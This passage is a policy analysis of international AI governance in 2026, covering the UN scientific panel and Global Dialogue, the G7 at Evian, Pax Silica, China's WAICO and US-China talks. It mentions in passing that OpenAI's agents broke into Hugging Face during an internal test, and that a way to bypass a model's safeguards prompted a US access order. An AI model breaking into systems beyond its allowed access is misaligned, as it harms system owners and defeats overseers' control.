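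The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reported that several members warned the same day against apocalyptic language about AI. Bengio wanted scientists to separate what they know from what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate. Making that distinction is probably the most useful thing either body does for a government without its own experts, which otherwise has to choose between the companies' assurances and former employees' alarm.

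### Why governments do not approve the text

Governments have much less control over these reports than over those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Scientists write the IPCC's assessments, but government delegates approve each summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The underlying chapters do not need line-by-line approval. In Berlin in 2014, for example, delegates cut charts of emissions by country income group from a summary, but the underlying report kept the analysis.

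Government nominees comment on the International AI Safety Report, but its writers decide what it says. Governments had more say over the UN panel at the start, because they set its scope and voted on its members, but the members then had full discretion over the text. The members claim only "a broad consensus" among themselves, and none has to endorse every point.

Line-by-line approval by governments gives the IPCC's climate summaries unusual authority. A government that has accepted a sentence cannot easily dispute it at the next negotiation, and its officials have had to read the science closely. But the process is slow, and a determined government can weaken the wording. Under the IPCC's rules, the United States could have held up the UN panel's July report for months or fought to remove the word "unravelling" in September. The panel probably could not have assessed the Hugging Face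 incident within about two months of its disclosure under those rules.

The two AI bodies have stayed fast and candid by not requiring governments to accept their findings or explain why they reject them. A minister can praise a report and then ignore it. When the Assembly appointed the UN panel, Britain's representative proposed a partial remedy, urging the panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling differences of opinion. This would make the findings harder to dismiss, and it would not give anyone a veto.

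For now, keeping the AI reports independent seems better than having governments approve them line by line. Such approval would probably have weakened the reports, as negotiation weakened the summits' description of severe risk. It would be more valuable if the main governments decided to negotiate limits and needed a set of facts that none of them could later reject.

### Whether the evidence has led to action

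Bengio told Transformer that AI was advancing much faster than the means of managing its risks, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". He thinks that as evidence of danger accumulates, each country will see that it needs its rivals to follow rules, as happened with nuclear weapons.

There is little evidence for this so far. Laws and regulatory decisions that cite either report are hard to find. The reports may still have had influence, since a bill's background papers may cite them and officials can learn from a report without citing it. But the EU passed its AI Act in 2024, before the first full edition appeared, and the official uses that are easy to find are modest. The Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026*, for example, is a web page that names the country's nominee and summarises the findings.

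The New Delhi summit was a fair test because the second edition's findings were expected to inform the discussions. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword in which he picked out model evaluations, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" safety commitments as practical ways to reduce serious failures. The declaration his government then presented to the summit mentioned neither thresholds nor risk. Vaishnaw had apparently accepted the evidence, so ignorance of it cannot explain the omissions.

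On the day in September that the UN panel released its brief, 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The brief probably did not prompt the declaration, since 22 governments could hardly have negotiated one that same day. The summer's hacking incidents are a likelier cause, as they are for the White House Accord eight days later. Guterres also noted a call for states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models crossed capability thresholds, which would revive the idea that the Seoul ministers never completed.

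Incidents seem to have prompted governments to act faster than two editions of the reports did. The reports may still influence how governments respond to an incident, because they give officials an explanation of what went wrong that does not come from the company responsible. Any resulting rules will probably be national. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in July that Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union, considered binding global frameworks essentially unachievable in the current political climate.

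The next annual report from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will inform the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*. The members also plan further briefs, and their list of subjects includes how well different governance instruments work. If they can find the evidence, a brief on that subject would help a legislature choose between a voluntary commitment and a statute.

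## The United Nations dialogue and the rival American and Chinese groupings

The UN scientific panel presents its findings to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to every member state. The dialogue first met in July 2026. In the five weeks around that meeting, the G7 leaders met company heads in France, the United States enlarged a group of technology partners called Pax Silica, and China founded an intergovernmental AI organisation in Shanghai.

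| Forum | Date in 2026 | Who took part | United States | China | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 summit, Evian | 15–17 June | Seven members and invited guests | Yes | No | Nine declarations |
| Pax Silica summit, Washington | 25–26 June | 24 signatories after the meeting | Yes | No | Joint statement by 35 countries |
| UN Global Dialogue, Geneva | 6–7 July | At least 163 national delegations | Yes | Yes | Summary by the co-chairs |
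| World AI Cooperation Organization, Shanghai | 16 July | 29 founders, later 38 | No | Yes | Founding treaty |

### The UN dialogue in Geneva

The General Assembly established the dialogue in resolution 79/325, adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The resolution provides for an annual meeting of up to two days, as Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* explains. The dialogue is meant to facilitate discussion of subjects ranging from safe AI to human rights and open-source models.

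The United States did not prevent that consensus, but it publicly opposed the project within a month. It spoke against it in the Security Council the day before the launch in September 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Michael Kratsios told the UN, and later repeated in New Delhi, that his government rejected global governance of AI, according to Axios (2025).

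*Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, reports that more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended the first session. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives lower figures of over 3,000 participants, including more than 60 ministers, and 163 national delegations.

The UN had spent the previous six months collecting more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building (help with computing power, data, skills and institutions), while most other groups put safety first.

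The governments' preference makes sense given where companies build models. Costa Rica's representative told the session on safety that American institutions had produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. A government with no developer to regulate may well gain more from trained staff than from a safety standard it cannot apply. It may also need those staff before it can write or enforce an AI law, so capacity-building and safety overlap. But if most governments ask for capacity-building first, Washington and Beijing face less pressure to offer a safety standard.

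The national statements followed the same pattern. China's ambassador, Jia Guide, wanted the UN to be the "main channel" for AI governance, with a focus on capacity-building. He defined digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products without being forced to take sides, according to *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He spoke six days after Washington lifted an order that had cut foreign users off from two leading American models.

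The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. According to an attendee's notes, *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* (Richardson, 2026), she said that companies often understand AI development better than governments do. She wanted countries to involve industry in shaping standards. The European Union's representative, by contrast, warned against a race to the bottom and asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline.

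Human rights also divided the delegations. EJIL: Talk! found no mention of them in the statements of Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all referred to international human rights law. Uruguay had also delivered the Group of 77's statement (Group of 77, 2026). That statement may have omitted human rights because large groups often have to leave out what only some of their members want.

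### What the safety session proposed

The most useful proposal came from Costa Rica, whose representative co-chaired the session on safety. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, she said the world did not need more AI principles but "a common way to prove they're being implemented". She proposed that before the 2027 meeting governments work on shared terminology, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and methods for testing models in many languages. Later they could recognise one another's tests, audits and certificates.

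This would let each country write its own rules while making the evidence usable across borders. A regulator in San José could rely on an audit done in Seoul, and a company would not have to repeat the work for every market. But the plan depends on somebody having already required the audit. It could make domestic regulation cheaper, particularly for small countries, but would not replace it.

Two speakers described how hard the work is. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, said that Japan had begun comparing the G7's Hiroshima framework with guidelines from ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, and had found some gaps but far more common ground. But Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company, said that his company had tried to use AI to map one set of rules onto another and found that the same word could mean different requirements. For example, he said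 that "transparency" in an international technical standard means that a company can explain its model, while under the EU's AI Act it means keeping logs and other evidence. Governments could therefore agree on Costa Rica's shared terms and still demand different documents.

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told the same session that the dialogue was "not a top-down platform". He hoped it would connect national approaches in practical ways, for example by linking regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision.

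The co-chairs of the whole dialogue, from El Salvador and Estonia, published their summary by early September. They saw governments converging in four areas, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI's promise for development, provided countries weigh its benefits against its risks
- the need to close gaps in computing power, data and skills
- human rights, and above all the protection of children
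- the need for international cooperation, with the UN as a place to convene.

Dangerous capabilities are not on this list. According to a co-chair of the safety session, Secretary-General António Guterres had asked on the first day for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them. That request resembles the thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul in 2024, and it was no more successful.

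The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis. The UN describes the dialogue as annual, but experts at a closed discussion, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, said its current mandate covers only one more meeting.

### The order that cut off foreign users

On Friday 12 June 2026, three days before the G7 summit, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the order applied to any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States". It covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to a company statement in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Anthropic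 shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

The government cited national security but gave Anthropic no details. According to Malay Mail's *US bans foreign access to Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), the company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

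Ten days before it sent the letter, the administration had disclaimed mandatory licensing in its executive order on frontier models. It then used export controls to take two such models off the market within hours. No summit had obliged a frontier developer to do anything comparable. A government that wants to accelerate AI development can evidently still stop a model when it chooses, but it has declined to say in advance when it will do so.

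The order is still a poor model of safety regulation. It used the power to halt, as a safety law might, but without a public standard, a published finding or any known independent inspection. It also treated a researcher in London the same as one in Beijing. If the concern really was a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, American criminals could have exploited it as easily as foreign ones, and the order protected against American criminals only because Anthropic did more than the order required.

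### The G7 at Evian

The order changed what G7 leaders wanted to discuss with the companies. On the last day of the summit, they had lunch with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and with executives from smaller developers such as France's Mistral AI, Canada's Cohere and India's Sarvam AI.

Financial Express reported that President Macron, the host, called regulation "imperative" because of AI's effect on democracies. He accepted that advanced models pose security risks but called the American order "a bad thing" in some respects. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, wanted countries to depend less on a handful of AI providers and thought it would be a mistake not to learn from the disruption. Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, appealed to shared interests, pointing out that Europe and America use each other's technology and have interconnected financial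 systems.

Sam Altman of OpenAI told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." He said that companies develop the technology and citizens make the rules. Strickland's remarks in Geneva three weeks later tended toward the opposite view, since she wanted governments to rely on industry as a full partner. A company risks little by asking for rules in general terms, and Altman did not say in his speech which rules OpenAI would accept. Still, the speech makes it harder for governments to claim that industry opposition stops them from regulating.

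*China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reports that the leaders also discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the best American models. For an ally, this would be better than a sudden ban. But Washington could withdraw the access, and governments that depend on it may hesitate to pass rules American companies dislike. This could give some force to Vance's warning in Paris against "tightening the screws" on those companies, whether or not anyone intends this.

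The G7 adopted nine declarations at Evian. Press Club Brussels (2026) lists three of them, on development partnerships, an Ebola outbreak and cancer. Tanner and colleagues describe AI commitments in a fourth, on protecting children online. In it, the leaders called for safety by design, age-appropriate chatbots and joint action against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. They also wanted to replace isolated national rules with a compatible framework among advanced economies. Even child protection was contentious, and Modern Ghana reported that European pressure for more of it had annoyed the United States.

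Leaders discussed sharing information on AI incidents, but the texts did not mention the G7's own Hiroshima reporting scheme, although a new version had come out less than a month earlier. The leaders therefore missed an easy chance to ask the developers who were meeting with them to file reports.

The Commerce Department lifted its order thirteen days after the summit. The timing is consistent with pressure from allies, but Anthropic may equally have satisfied officials about the security problem. If the allies did contribute, the model's return to sale would be the summit's most concrete effect on a frontier model.

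### Pax Silica, the American alternative

The United States cooperates with other governments on AI but prefers to choose its partners. In June 2026 a State Department official opposed global AI standards but saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov/FCW's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). One American objection to standards from bodies such as the UN is that Russia and China can help shape them.

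Pax Silica is the clearest example of the method the United States prefers. The State Department launched it in December 2025, with a non-binding declaration, to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI technology and rare earths. Ten partners, including the EU, Germany, Argentina and Kazakhstan, joined at a second summit in June. The United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. The State Department then offered grants of between $1 million and $50 million, starting with a pilot project to speed shipments of chips and minerals through Panama's ports.

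None of this concerns the safety of frontier models. The summit also took place while foreigners still had no access to Fable 5, and many signatories wanted assurances that this would not happen again, according to the experts in Tanner and colleagues' account. Several of them questioned what Pax Silica had to offer without a public framework or roadmap. A joint statement on growth evidently did not settle the partners' most immediate worry, whether their companies could rely on American AI at all.

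### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

On the day the Evian summit ended, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said Beijing was speeding up work on a global AI organisation and invited every country to join. Premier Li Qiang had proposed the organisation in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*).

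The founders included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian states, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. The experts at the closed discussion were right that no Western government had joined WAICO, but this count does not support their description of it as having few African participants. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and by November WAICO had 38 signatories.

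WAICO is more ambitious in legal form than anything else governments did on AI that summer. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its founding agreement is a treaty, so signing is only the first step. In November, China became the first country to ratify it, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement in a decree that took effect on 26 November, according to the Russian business site Klerk. It is unclear whether the treaty is in force yet. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) described the organisation in November as still preparing to become fully operational.

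A treaty can bind states to very little. WAICO's stated aim is to make AI safe, fair and beneficial, but the activities Klerk lists are exchanging technology, aligning national strategies, running joint research and education projects, and bringing AI into industry and medicine. Neither Gokce nor Klerk mentions a duty on developers, a right to inspect them or a penalty. The experts cited by Tanner and colleagues called the organisation more an exercise in optics than a source of clear commitments. But WAICO is less than five months old, and as a permanent organisation with members and a headquarters, it could take on safety work later.

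China did address safety elsewhere at the Shanghai conference. The chair's statement called for risk management and stronger safeguards for frontier models, according to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026). The week before, in Geneva, a Chinese government research academy had invited organisations around the world to pool their methods for evaluating models. Since China is outside the existing network of testing institutes, it may be building a second one.

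Chinese domestic law may be a better guide to what Beijing takes seriously. Some of the experts said that it uses the categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk from the international scientific reports. If so, those reports have influenced binding rules in one of the two countries where such rules matter most, without WAICO's help. The experts disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously before seeing evidence of human-level AI.

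Guterres attended the signing and treated the organisation as supporting the UN's work. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," he said in Shanghai, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had said in 2025 that it hoped WAICO and the UN dialogue would reinforce each other. They could also compete, because a developing country that wants help with AI can now get it in Shanghai, on terms that China influences more than any other country.

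### Whether a forum matters without Washington

The United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 per cent. A forum that excludes the United States therefore has little direct influence over frontier development. The experts whose views Tanner and colleagues summarise agreed that American engagement would improve any forum's chances of success. They also doubted that the UN would achieve much of substance unless the United States and China first cooperated on particular problems, such as incidents involving models that anyone can download.

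However, American attendance was clearly not enough to secure commitments about frontier models. The president was at Evian and a White House adviser spoke in Geneva, but neither meeting produced any. China, the leading member of WAICO, already regulates some of the world's most capable developers, so it could have offered limits on them without waiting for other countries. It offered technology and training instead. The American and Chinese governments both want to spread their own AI, which explains the lack of safety commitments at least as well as either government's absence from a particular meeting.

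Other countries can still influence American developers through their own markets. If thirty governments required the same incident report before a model could go on sale, a company would probably write the report once and send it to all of them. Talks could settle what goes in the report, roughly as Costa Rica proposed, but each country would need its own law to require it. Richardson's notes on the final session in Geneva list help with "effective national laws" among three priorities, so the UN dialogue's participants seem to agree.

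Market rules would work best for products on sale. They would do much less about a model that a company is still training or uses only internally, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Only the developer's home government can easily demand access to such a model. A developer might also leave a small market, or the US government might close it, as it did for everyone outside the United States in June.

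### What middle powers gain

Middle powers are countries with some economic or diplomatic weight but none of the leading AI developers. Their most obvious gain from the UN dialogue is a say in the discussions. Costa Rica's representative cited the UN panel's finding that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, take no meaningful part in the main discussions of AI governance. In Geneva they could at least set part of the agenda, but African delegates complained that visa refusals keep their experts out of such meetings.

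They also gain room to bargain. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July. Brazil was a guest at Evian and a founder of WAICO. El Salvador and Costa Rica joined the American group days before their representatives took leading roles at the UN. These governments can accept Chinese training and American chips without treating the two groupings as exclusive. Several companies have also turned to Chinese models, or a mix of Chinese and American ones, where American products are harder to get or afford.

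This flexibility has so far done very little to improve safety. A country that can choose between two suppliers can ask for lower prices, better access or a data centre. It could also ask for test results, but none of the summer's texts records a country doing so. The middle powers also compete for the same investment, which discourages any of them from making the first demand.

Acting together would reduce that problem, and they have most of what they need to try. Several belong to the network of testing institutes, and the EU has the AI Act. South Korea will co-chair the UN dialogue in New York in May 2027, seven weeks before the next leaders' summit opens in Geneva, and could put the unfinished thresholds from Seoul back on the agenda there.

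## Talks between the United States and China, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese companies build most frontier models, so an agreement between the two countries would cover developers that the wider forums have barely affected. The two governments held official talks on AI in 2024, under Joe Biden, and in 2026, under Donald Trump. The talks have produced a pledge on nuclear weapons, a standing dialogue and a plan for an incident channel. Neither government has yet used them to limit what its own developers may do.

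### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to the talks at their San Francisco summit in November 2023. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and discussed AI's risks and global governance. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) calls the exchange "in-depth, professional, and constructive", which is standard diplomatic praise, and mentions no agreement from the meeting.

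The two governments sent different kinds of officials to the talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American team, which included senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. The Chinese team had support from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission and the internet regulator. Geopolitechs infers from this difference that Washington saw the talks as a specialised channel for managing risk, while Beijing saw them as one part of building a steadier relationship, much as climate talks had been. By 2026 the American approach had moved closer to the Chinese one.

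In November 2024, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is still the clearest limit on AI that leaders of the two countries have agreed on. It was easy to accept, since neither government had shown any wish to let a machine make that decision. Neither can check whether the other is complying, because that would mean inspecting its nuclear command systems. The pledge applies to armed forces and places no duty on companies that develop AI.

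### The gap, and the Beijing summit of May 2026

Officials had planned a second round after Geneva, but it never took place. Fudan University blames the second Trump administration, which never put the round on the agenda. The Biden administration had also let eight months pass without holding it, so the change of president may not fully explain why it never happened. Over roughly the same period, the government testing institutes, which had permanent staff and technical work to finish, completed three joint exercises.

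Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On the way home he said that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to "launch government-to-government dialogue on AI", although their governments had already launched such a dialogue in 2024. Neither side published an agenda.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest American account, telling CNBC that the "two AI superpowers" would set up a protocol on best practices to make sure "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Fudan University points out that this turned attention from the two states' rivalry to a danger they share, such as terrorists or criminals using frontier models to attack banks.

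Both governments can easily agree that terrorists should not have dangerous models. But many of the best Chinese models are open, so anyone can download them, including non-state actors. A serious protocol would therefore have to restrict how Chinese companies release their models, and American companies that publish open models would face the same restrictions. The lists of results the two governments published in September do not mention a protocol.

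Bessent also said that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". He said the United States would put American practices and values into its models and "roll those out to the world". These statements may have helped win support for the talks in Washington, but they gave Beijing little reason to treat American safety practices as neutral.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

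In early September, Reuters reported that Bessent would lead a dialogue in the middle of the month. *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described it as the first official talks between the two countries solely about AI since Trump returned to office.

AI shared the agenda with trade when Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the meeting as consultations on economic and trade issues and, despite its headline, gives AI a single sentence at the end. In the AI discussions, Bessent concentrated on creating a channel for incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

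Xi arrived in Washington three days later for a state visit. On 24 September, the main day of talks, Trump wrote that he expected super intelligence to feature prominently but preferred to "leave it exactly where it is". He added, "That is China's position also." Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Trump expected the summit to produce no guardrails. By the end of the visit on 25 September, the two governments had agreed to a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, which did not require them to change policy.

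The United States and China published separate accounts instead of a joint text. The White House released a fact sheet late that evening, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China published a list of results the next day, which appears in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026).

| | American text | Chinese text, as reported in English |
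|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The leaders "agreed to establish" it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next meeting | An "exchange" by November 2026 | A "round" in November |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |

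The Chinese list also records a separate promise by the two armed forces to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

The two governments describe the dialogue's purpose in almost identical terms, which suggests that the negotiators agreed on the substance and let each government choose the name. The White House claimed that the two countries had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI". Chinese official reports still say "AI", and Washington does not seem to have objected.

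Both sides could accept this because the name had political value for Trump and no downside for Beijing. Trump had introduced the name at the UN General Assembly shortly before the summit, according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026). He argues that "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. With a separate American fact sheet, he could announce that China had accepted the name. China could keep the ordinary term in its own text, consistent with its existing rules and the law it is drafting.

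The texts also impose no duties that depend on whether the technology is called "AI" or "super intelligence". Many researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people, so a treaty on "super intelligence" might cover many fewer models than a treaty on AI. The two governments can exchange views without agreeing on what the term covers, but they would need to agree before setting a rule about which models a company must test. They already use different criteria at home to decide which models need special attention, and the texts do not reconcile them.

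The difference over the next meeting could matter more than the one over the name. A "round" suggests that officials will hold a session of the dialogue, while almost any conversation could count as an "exchange". Yonhap took the American phrase to refer to the meeting that Trump and Xi were already expected to hold in Shenzhen.

### Bessent's offer to share testing practice

Bessent gave more detail on 10 November in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement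 "firmly in command of this technology".

Bessent's offer to exchange testing methods comes closer to the inspection that a safety law would provide than anything else an official has proposed in these talks, but he did not offer to share test results or give Chinese evaluators access to American models. An exchange of methods could still help, because the testing institutes found that small differences in how they ran a test could change a model's score substantially. If American and Chinese testers someday compare their findings on biological weapons, they will need to know whether they measured the same thing.

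The offer is hard to reconcile with other American policy, since NIST works with allied testers partly to counter authoritarian influence. Bessent's government had also been slow to explain to Americans the practice he was offering to discuss with Beijing.

He also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, whose interests "will not always coincide".

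### What the governments published in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November 2026, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit. The meeting lasted about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), and they also had tariffs, farm goods, Iran and Taiwan to discuss.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions AI in one sentence. Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua does not report that Trump agreed with this. It does report that the two sides agreed to map out an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", a phrase they had adopted in May.

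The United States had not published its own account of the meeting at the time of Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, and it does not seem to have published one since. The White House's *ICYMI* (2026), released the same day, promotes an interview Trump gave to Fox News from Shenzhen and is not a record of the talks.

The two governments did sign one text that day, a declaration with Russia. The three leaders repeated the principle that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should fight one. They also promised talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The declaration would have been a natural place to repeat the Lima pledge and bring Russia into it. Global Times does not mention AI in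 its summary, so the leaders probably did not do so.

### Bessent's account of a military agreement

The most significant claim about Shenzhen comes only from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. He called this one of the trip's major achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the Reuters report of the interview.

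Bessent described the agreement in different ways. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. A rule requiring human involvement in every military decision would cover a drone that chooses its own target, but a rule limited to major operations might not, because a general could order an offensive and leave thousands of smaller decisions to machines.

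"Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in Lima. An officer given a few seconds to approve each target a system proposes is involved in the decision but may not control it.

For now, this is one American's account, but Bessent was in the room, so the leaders probably did discuss something of this kind, and it is consistent with Xi's remark about human control. If they agreed on the broad version, they extended the Lima pledge from nuclear weapons to all military force, which would be the most important result of any of these talks. But Xinhua's report of the meeting does not mention military AI, and without a text neither country's armed forces can know what the other thinks it promised.

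### Whether the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails"

Some headlines, such as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), made the result sound much firmer than it was. The quoted phrase comes from an NBC interview in which Trump said, "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails." He added that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition" of "minimum", so they had agreed, at most, that some unspecified limits would be desirable.

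Trump went a little further at a White House press conference on 20 November, saying that AI "may be too super" and so "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention guardrails.

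The claim that the two countries have agreed on guardrails is therefore wrong, or at least premature. Trump has announced that he intends to agree on some, but at the same press conference he said, "Whoever wins SI wins." He had raised the possibility of guardrails in May and dismissed it in September, so his position in November may not last either. If he followed through, it would be a real change. He has long argued that regulation would help China win, and a limit that applied equally to both countries would largely answer that objection.

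### Whether the dialogue met in November

The Chinese text had promised a round of the dialogue in November. By 4 December it was still unclear whether one had taken place.

Bessent's speech and Yonhap's interpretation both suggest that Washington may have counted the leaders' meeting itself as the "exchange" it had promised by November. If so, the United States kept its promise, though AI was only one of several subjects discussed in an hour. That conversation is harder to call a round of talks, since specialists would need much longer to compare how they test models. Officials may also have met separately without announcing it. On the day of the summit, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that the two sides were due to settle the details of the incident channel in the following days.

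The Board of Trade, which came out of the May summit, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and China's commerce ministry announced the meeting on the day Trump and Xi met. Beijing announced no session on AI, though it had good reason to publicise one because Xi had just called for more communication on the subject. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that no formal session on AI had taken place by then.

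### Talking while tightening chip controls

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Chinese companies that cannot buy the best chips can rent time on them in other countries' data centres, and the new rule limits this. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

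The administration had begun closing such loopholes. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the chip rule. The commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures.

In his speech at the Asia-Pacific summit, Trump also said he opposed, and would not allow, any "globalist" regulation of AI or any attempt to control and stifle it, according to Veja. He did admit that AI had some negative aspects that called for great care. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presented Trump's and Xi's positions as contrasting.

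The talks survived all this partly because they did not require Trump to regulate anything. The two governments have confined them to dangers that threaten both countries, such as a serious accident, a misunderstanding between their armed forces or an attack by criminals. Neither has to slow its AI development to discuss these. Bessent told CNBC that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were using, was for American companies to stay ahead. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

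Attaching AI to the trade talks has also protected the AI dialogue. Trade negotiators meet often because both governments need them to, whereas the separate AI dialogue of 2024 lapsed after one session. An earlier Fudan University commentary explained the change in much the same way, calling the trade teams a relatively frequent and stable channel. China also had an interest in continuing the talks. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that "Trump is Xi's best option" for stopping a spiral of further export controls. Leaving the talks over the November rule would have made that spiral harder to stop.

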